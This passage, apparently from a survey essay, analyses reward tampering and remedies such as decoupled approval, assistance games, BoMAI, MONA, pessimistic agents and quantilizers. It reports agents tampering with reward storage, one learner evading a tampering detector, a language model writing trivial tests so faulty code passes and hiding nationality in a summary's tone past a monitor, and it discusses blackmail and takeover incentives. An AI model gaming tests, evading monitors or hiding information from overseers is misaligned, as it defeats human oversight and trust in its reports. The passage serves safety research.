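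The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval for $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. With the REINFORCE type of update, the average change in the network's settings is proportional to

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]
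$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The corruption therefore drops out on average. Separating $c$ from the rest of the expression requires drawing the two actions independently.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback for every question. The no-free-lunch theorem showed that some restriction of this kind on the corruption is necessary. A sheet of paper violates the assumption because it replaces the true number. If the sheet reads 1, average feedback in the example is 0.73 for honest work and 0.28 for covering the camera. Honest work still has an advantage, though it shrinks to 0.45, so the method can tolerate some departures from the assumption.

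It has more trouble with what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only for questions about those same actions. Suppose covering the camera makes every question about covering the camera return 1 and leaves other answers unchanged. If the agent covers the camera with probability $p$, the average feedback for covering is $0.2+0.8p$, which exceeds 0.7 when $p$ is above 0.625. An agent that starts below this threshold would learn to stop covering the camera, but one that starts above it would learn to always cover it.

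Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where two movable blocks store the feedback. The table shows their results for the task with the locked door. An episode counts as tampering if the stored number differs from the true one by more than 10 at any point.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
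| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true reward that nothing can alter | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent trained with decoupled approval tampered no more than one that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably only bumped into the blocks by accident. But most of the improvement over standard learning came from short-sighted approval, and decoupling reduced tampering further, from 18 to 6 per cent. In a version based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

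When the researchers tried the detector on a separate standard learner, it caught every episode with tampering. But a learner that trained against the detector evaded it by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval has no detector that an agent could learn to fool, because it doesn't require the supervisor to recognise tampering.

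*MONA* (2025) develops a method that combines approval with a short planning horizon, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies that method in a game where the agent can block a camera and then score twice. The method is aimed at tampering that takes several steps, not single-step tampering, so decoupling could complement it.

Decoupled approval leaves Premise 5 intact, since the agent can still reach the blocks, but it is meant to ensure that feedback during training doesn't reward tampering. This guarantee requires accurate approval. In the experiments, approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have a harder task, because they would have to judge actions that never happen. The guarantee also doesn't establish how a neural network generalises. A network might learn to seek high ratings for their own sake, and then pursue that goal when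 it encounters a new way to get them.

### Inferring what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning dispenses with numerical reward as the statement of the goal. The agent watches a person and looks for the reward function that would make their behaviour sensible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turns this into what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Only the human knows $\theta$, which specifies the goal. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and updates it by watching what the human does:

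$$
P(\theta \mid a^H, s) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\;\pi^H(a^H \mid s;\theta)
$$

The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ would act this way. A common choice of likelihood assumes people usually pick better actions but sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose a person wants either an apple or a pear, and a robot assumes that people reach for the fruit they want nine times out of ten. The robot starts at even odds. After seeing the person reach for an apple, it puts the probability that they want an apple at 0.9. Bringing the wrong fruit scores 0. Bringing the right one scores 1 if it is a pear but only 0.6 if it is an apple, because the apples are far away. The expected score is 0.54 for an apple and 0.1 for a pear, so the robot fetches an apple.

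In this game, the robot sees the person's actions directly, whereas a real robot sees them through a camera. Cohen and colleagues list inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches that concern them, and Cohen's general worry applies to it. He writes that, without special design choices, advanced agents that plan over the long term are likely to intervene in any physical system meant to produce observations that they treat as informative about their goal.

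The fruit example shows how the problem could return. Suppose the robot can show its camera a recorded clip of the person reaching for a pear. One part of its program predicts the camera's images, and a separate part infers the person's goal from the images without checking where they came from. Playing two clips would raise the probability that the person wants pears from 0.1 to 0.9. If the robot scores a plan by the beliefs it would hold afterwards, it expects a score of 0.9 from playing the clips and handing over a pear, which is higher than 0.54, so it plays the clips.

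### The reply that evidence is only evidence

A robot that understands what the clip is would gain nothing from playing it. The clip would look the same whatever the person wanted, so after playing it the robot should still think there is a 0.1 probability that the person wants pears. It would still expect 0.1 from handing over a pear, so it has no reason to deceive itself.

The agent even has a reason to keep the camera clear. If it watches the real person reach once more before deciding, its expected score rises from 0.54 to about 0.576, because it would switch to pears if it saw the person reach for one. Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams to argue for this reply in general. In their model, data about the person's goal affect the score only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent's only instrumental reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. This could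 still cause trouble, since an agent might forcefully interrogate somebody to learn what they want.

The guarantee depends on assumptions like those for current-reward-function optimization. The data mustn't affect the world except through the agent, and the score mustn't depend directly on the data. The data must also carry no information about anything else the agent wants to know. Under these conditions, the reply seems right to me about the ideal agent, and it answers the worry that the agent would change its evidence to get an easier goal.

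This approach requires a lot from the designers, however. The robot has to know that footage it has faked isn't the person's behaviour, and it can't learn this by checking its inferences against the true goal, which it never observes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designers must specify the likelihood themselves. The usual assumption that the person acts roughly sensibly isn't enough, because faked footage needn't look like sensible behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the meaning of a single action depends on the person's entire policy, since the robot has to know what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

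The designers also have to specify whose goal counts. Suppose the robot gives a probability $q$ to the hypothesis that its task is to serve the figure in the camera's picture, whoever or whatever that is. This proximal hypothesis fits all its past footage as well as the distal one does. On the proximal hypothesis, playing the two clips and handing over a pear scores 0.9, and on the distal hypothesis it scores 0.1. The plan beats fetching an apple if

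$$
0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) \;>\; 0.54,
$$

that is, if $q$ is above 0.55. The magic-box agent could test its two hypotheses by watching its reward, but this robot receives no reward that could settle the matter. Its initial odds are permanent, for good or ill.

The reply therefore denies Premise 3. An assistance game assigns the proximal hypothesis zero probability because it defines $\theta$ as the person's goal. In a physical robot, that definition is only as reliable as the part of the program that identifies the person. If a video-recognition network supplies the "human action" and the program treats its output as always correct, the program is in effect learning the goal of the figure in the video rather than the person's goal.

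Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative that avoids specifying the likelihood. The agent predicts what reward function its users would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, and then maximizes that function. Since nobody would have manipulated the users under the safe policy, the agent gains nothing by manipulating them now. It can learn from experience how users respond, provided that they would respond in the same way under the safe policy. But the function still needs inputs, and if those are camera pictures, the agent can still use the sheet of paper to raise its score.

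Recent work has made assistance games much easier to solve. Earlier studies had around ten or fewer possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about $10^{400}$ in a Minecraft-like world. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to cooperate over repeated rounds, with a proven limit on how far they fall short of a set fraction of the best joint result. These advances help solve a game that somebody has already specified. *AssistanceZero* draws its goals from a predefined distribution, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* assumes that both players know the prior, so neither paper's assistant has to work out from raw data what the data are about.

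*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. If some human values can't be compared on a single scale, there is no true $\theta$ for the robot to find.

For learned systems, the reply also depends on how well a network estimates its own uncertainty. Uesato and colleagues call this a key difficulty for methods that infer a hidden reward function, and they list not needing such estimates as an advantage of decoupled approval. A robot that is wrongly certain of $\theta$ has no reason to keep watching the person. If it also wrongly treats the person's attempt to correct it as uninformative, it will carry on as before.

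## Agents limited by horizon, imitation or caution

Designers can also leave the goal as a number that the agent receives through a camera, and restrict how the agent plans to increase that number. They can shorten its planning horizon, isolate it from the outside world, make it assume the worst case, or keep its actions close to what a person would do.

### Short horizons

An agent that considers only the next reward when choosing each action has no use for the paper test, because it has no later decision in which to use the result. An agent that considers a few more rewards usually gains too little from the test to justify it, so Premise 4 fails.

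A short horizon can also make taking lasting control less rewarding than honest work. Suppose an agent counts reward for 60 minutes and gets 0.7 a minute from honest work. Taking control would require $k$ minutes without any reward, after which the agent would get 1 a minute. Over the hour, taking control yields $60-k$ and honest work yields 42, so even if success is certain, the agent should attempt a takeover only if it needs less than 18 minutes. For a horizon of a year, the limit is about 110 days. On Hear This Idea, Cohen says he finds it hard to imagine that an agent optimizing only the next hour's reward would take over the world, but the prospect of testing how far developers can safely lengthen the horizon makes him nervous.

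A short horizon gives much less protection against small-scale tampering. Once the 60-minute agent knows that its reward depends on the camera's picture, it can work honestly for 59 minutes and hold up a sheet with a 1 on it in the last minute. This gains it 0.3 in reward, and the prospect of being shut down afterwards wouldn't deter it because it doesn't count later rewards. Unlike a far-sighted agent, it would have no reason to hide the tampering, so its operators could see it and correct the design.

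Cohen warns that the agent might interfere with whatever ends its hour. If the hour lasts until a clock sends a signal, an agent that stops the clock goes on collecting reward that counts. Spending 40 minutes breaking the clock would be well worthwhile if the hour then never ended, even though it wouldn't be within a normal hour. Developers should therefore ask how long the agent would need to break the clock, which may be far less time than it would need to take over the world. An agent whose formula adds up exactly sixty rewards doesn't have this incentive, because a sixty-first reward wouldn't count even if the clock stopped.

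### A sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen and colleagues combine a short horizon with physical isolation. Their agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), is sealed in a room with its human operator, whereas older proposals let a boxed AI talk to somebody outside, who might then act for it. The agent displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1.

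The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the program gives a reward of 0 for every remaining step and ends the episode before the door moves. BoMAI plans only for the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then that episode's rewards are already fixed. Premise 5 therefore fails for the outside world, since no plan that relies on events there can raise the current episode's reward. BoMAI may still manipulate the operator while both are in the room.

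Premise 2 also fails for BoMAI. At the start of an episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model and plans as if it were true, so its planning includes no uncertainty that an experiment could resolve. A human mentor, separate from the operator, does the exploring. BoMAI hands whole episodes to the mentor, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn.

The remaining danger is that BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number a memory cell in its computer holds. It might then try to trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that later alters the cell. Past data can't rule this belief out, so the designers have to make it improbable from the start.

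They do so by penalising memory. Each world-model has a limited number of memory cells, $\ell$, for computing an episode's rewards from its actions, and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode doesn't need the cells that would track it. If tracking the outside world takes 40 extra cells and $\beta$ is one half, the model that tracks it starts out about a trillion times less likely than the one that doesn't.

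Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. Writing $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the model BoMAI uses in episode $i$, they prove that

$$
\lim_{\beta\to 0}\; \Pr\big[\,\hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign in every episode after some episode } i_0\,\big] \;=\; 1.
$$

A severe enough memory penalty thus makes it as likely as the designers wish that BoMAI eventually stops having outside ambitions. The proof assumes that:

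- the true environment is among BoMAI's world-models, and the mentor's true policy is among the policies it considers;
- every world-model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one;
- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run. In support of the second, Cohen and colleagues report that successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but this is only distantly related to hypotheses about the origin of reward. The theorem also does not specify when $i_0$ occurs. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there.

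Another theorem shows that BoMAI's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of needing the mentor falls towards zero. But the memory penalty weakens the second guarantee, because it lowers the prior weight of the true environment, which also needs memory. The proof's upper limit on the mentor's work is inversely proportional to that weight. If the true environment needs 100 cells of memory, lowering $\beta$ from a half to a quarter raises the limit by a factor of about $10^{30}$, though the mentor's actual work might grow far less.

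BoMAI earns reward for convincing the operator, so being correct helps it only to the extent that the operator can recognize a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the previous answer, so that people get better at judging. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator's actions outside, so the operator could defeat it by doing nothing there. Cohen expects that developers could fix such faults by trial and error, since none of them threatens human survival. This seems right about deliberate plans, but a persuasive, mistaken answer about a drug could still hurt people if the operator acted on it.

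### Approval in place of foresight

An agent that optimizes one step at a time will do badly at long tasks unless something else identifies the useful steps. *MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives this job to an overseer. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In step $i$, training favours the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$
r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a),
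$$

where $s_i$ is the situation, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer has to give this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In a causal influence diagram of this method, no path runs from an action through later rewards to anything the agent is trained to maximize. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that would increase later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current step's reward and approval, for instance by misleading the overseer.

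The test closest to the magic box is Camera Dropbox, a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, up to 50 steps. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. An agent that pushes in one box in 6 steps would earn 0.94, while one that blocks the camera and pushes in both in 16 steps would earn 1.84. The designers' scoring gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second.

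Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA did not. The comparison was repeated with a neural network, over ten runs of each kind, and again ordinary training produced agents that blocked the camera, while MONA produced agents that pushed in one box. MONA training also removed the habit from a network that always blocked the camera at the start, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick by chance.

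In a variant with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, depending on the setting. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be without causing tampering. Real developers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest way to tamper takes. They would also lack this game's overseer, whose approval the researchers calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors some horizons still gave good results without tampering.

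The other two tests used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each:

- In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. After about 500 training steps, ordinary training produced a model that, asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times with a list already in order, and then code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list.
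- In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loan from its summary. The invented data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision, while income and expenses were right 70 per cent of the time. Without nationality, the best possible average reward was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to notice. MONA stayed at about 0.4.

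In the loan test, the benefit was lost when the researchers based approval on the decision that a separate, fixed model made from the summary. The trained model learned to influence that decision through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the outcome. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, because approval based on results restores the incentive.

MONA doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step. If the magic-box agent can hold up its sheet in one step, the immediate reward rises from 0.7 to 1. Suppose the overseer's approval adds 0.5 for honest work and 0.1 for covering the camera. Honest work then earns 1.2 in total and tampering earns 1.1, but only because the overseer disapproves strongly enough. If the approval is also read through the camera, holding up the sheet makes both numbers 1, so tampering earns 2 and honest work still earns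 1.2. MONA also removes only the incentive that this training would create, so a model that had already acquired some other goal might still tamper to pursue it.

### Assuming the worst

The pessimistic agent that Cohen designed to violate Premise 2 comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. In the notation of the earlier Bayesian rule, with $\mathcal M_{\text{pl}}$ for the world-models it finds most plausible, it picks the plan with the best worst case:

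$$
\pi^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_{\text{pl}}}\; \mathbb E^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\,\sum_k r_k\right].
$$

Two models are enough to make the agent decline the paper test in the earlier example, where 10,000 steps remain, the test reduces reward by 5, and the proximal hypothesis has a probability of 0.01.

| Plan | Total if the distal hypothesis is true | Total if the proximal hypothesis is true | Average | Worst case |
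|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Test, then do what the result favours | 6,995 | 9,995 | 7,025 | 6,995 |
| Take control without testing | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,080 | 2,000 |

An ordinary Bayesian planner chooses the test because it has the highest average. The pessimist works honestly, because in the worst case the test teaches it nothing useful and it loses 5. The pessimist would make the same choice with a longer horizon.

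The pessimist refuses by only a small margin, and would be indifferent if testing didn't reduce its reward. A third model gives it a stronger reason to refuse. On this model, reward follows the camera's picture but drops to 0 permanently if the agent ever tries to interfere. This is consistent with everything the agent has experienced, and it lowers the worst-case reward for testing or taking control to about 0.

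The third model matters most if the agent learns about its reward by accident. Suppose the third model starts with a probability of 0.001 and the plain proximal hypothesis with 0.01. A camera fault then refutes the distal hypothesis, which raises these probabilities to about 0.09 and 0.91. If the designers have the agent consider its most probable models until their combined probability reaches 90 per cent, it considers only the plain proximal hypothesis and takes control. If they make the agent more pessimistic by setting the cutoff at 95 per cent, it also considers the third model and keeps working.

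Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause any unprecedented event in a chosen class. The designers can make the probability of avoiding such events as close to 1 as they like and choose a class of any complexity, and they don't have to define which events are bad. Taking over the world would be unprecedented, so the result covers it if the chosen class includes it.

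An agent this cautious would at first refuse to do anything, since for every action some plausible model predicts disaster. When all its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place. If the mentor acts and no disaster follows, the agent can rule out the models that predicted one, and it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. The agent therefore learns from the mentor which actions are safe, and these could include interfering with the reward. If the mentor once held a printed card in front of the camera to calibrate it, the agent would have seen that the reward follows the card and that nothing terrible happens.

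A cautious agent passes up good opportunities. In the earlier example, a new drug cures either 80 or 20 per cent of patients, and the old one cures 60. With a hundred patients, trying the new drug once and then keeping whichever drug looks better yields 63.86 expected cures instead of 60. The pessimist never tries the new drug, because in the worst case it cures 20 per cent, so the pessimist would have to wait for the mentor to try it.

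Cohen nevertheless expects a pessimistic agent to outperform people, since it could draw many confident conclusions from watching them. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only for very simple sets of world-models. In Hear This Idea, Cohen praises RAMBO, a design by Marc Rigter and colleagues in which one neural network searches for actions that bring high reward while another searches for a world-model that fits the data but makes the reward low. He thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman. Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on learning from a fixed set of past data, where an agent can't run experiments anyway.

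### Copying a person

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and then does it. It can satisfy any number of the six premises without tampering, because it doesn't choose actions for the reward they bring. It is also an extreme case of a short horizon. Cohen agrees with his interviewers that one could describe learning to predict as reinforcement learning that rewards only the next prediction.

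He argues that imitation is safe because no human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious mistake in its predictions. He adds that other safety researchers disagree, but that none of their arguments has convinced him. An imitator is certain to make small mistakes. If each of its actions has a one-in-a-million chance of being something strange that no person would do, and it acts a thousand times a day, it will do something strange about once every three years. But nothing selects those actions for being useful in gaining power, and a takeover would need a long series of well-chosen actions.

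An agent that imitates people perfectly does only as well as they do. *MONA* includes a proof that its method can do better. If the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after it, the resulting agent improves on the expert's choice at each step and earns at least as much as the expert in every situation.

### Sampling from the better plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer lies between imitation and optimization. It starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans a person might make. It ranks the plans by expected reward, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one at random. With $q=1$ it is an imitator, and as $q$ shrinks towards 0 it becomes an optimizer.

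Let $P(x)$ be the probability of plan $x$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the rest of the plans multiplies the probability of those that remain by $1/q$, so no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. If $H(x)\ge 0$ is the harm that a plan does, then

$$
\mathbb E_Q[H] \;=\; \sum_x Q(x)H(x) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_x P(x)H(x) \;=\; \frac1q\,\mathbb E_P[H].
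$$

This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Suppose a trusted worker tampers with the camera on one day in a million, and that tampering always brings the highest reward. On other days, the worker's performance is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8.

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Chance of tampering | Average performance on honest days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.60 |
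| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.798 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 0.80 |
| 0.000001 | Certain | No honest days |

Most of the benefit comes from keeping the best tenth, and keeping a smaller fraction adds risk for very little gain. In other jobs the best plans might be rare and much better, which would be a stronger reason to choose a small $q$. The limit also applies only to a single choice of a whole plan. If the quantilizer chose ten actions in a row, each from the best tenth, a harmful sequence could become $10^{10}$ times as likely.

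Cohen thinks that if a quantilizer had an exact model of human behaviour, keeping only the best trillionth of the distribution would be very useful and still unlikely to lead to a takeover. But no learned model is exact. In a situation that is even slightly new, a good predictor gives a small probability to actions that no person would take, because it can't rule them out. If these have a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer that keeps the best trillionth can fill its whole selection with them, and, as Cohen puts it, is then "really just optimizing". The limit on harm still holds relative to the predictor's distribution, but that distribution no longer matches the trusted person's.

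Cohen's remedy is an imitator that assigns probability only to actions it is confident a person would take. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for a demonstration. It asks most often in unfamiliar situations, where independent help would have been most valuable.

The flaw may affect the more common practice of training a model for reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting behaviour, which for language models comes largely from imitating human text. *MONA* objects that this distance isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise, and that developers can't easily choose the right strength for the penalty if they can't detect the tampering. It makes a similar objection to quantilizers, which require someone to choose both $q$ and the trusted distribution.

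### What the restrictions cost

The designs differ most in which good plans they give up.

| Design | Premise it undermines | Can it do better than people? | Plans it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 4 | Yes, where results come quickly | Investments that pay off late |
| BoMAI | 2 and 5 | Cohen and colleagues expect so | Anything that needs direct action outside the room |
| MONA | 4 | Yes, where an overseer can recognise a good step | Strategies whose point the overseer can't see |
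| Pessimism | 2 | Cohen expects so | Untried plans that might go badly |
| Imitation | None, since it doesn't plan for reward | Not by design | Whatever people wouldn't do |
| Quantilizer | 2 | Yes, to a degree set by $q$ | Plans too rare in the trusted distribution |

Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol shows what can be lost by relying on human judgement. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it. A pessimistic agent might avoid the move because it was untried, and a quantilizer could play it only if its model of human players gave it enough probability. BoMAI could propose it if the operator rewarded winning. Avoiding such moves in Go has no safety benefit, since the score is exactly what the designers want.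 When the reward channel is faulty, however, a strategy that nobody understands could be either a brilliant plan or a way of interfering with the reward, such as covering the camera.

The designs also need different amounts of human work. BoMAI needs an operator in the room for every episode. The mentors for BoMAI and the pessimist do less as the agent learns. MONA needs judgements of individual steps during training. The overseer can delegate these to another model or a prediction market, but the delegate might then reward a trick without the overseer knowing.

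Developers can loosen most of these restrictions gradually, by lengthening the horizon, lowering the pessimist's cutoff or shrinking $q$, and each change may improve results for a while. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct tampering, and propose it for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. Cohen would prefer that developers use only imitation, and he offers his designs for other kinds of agent in case they won't.
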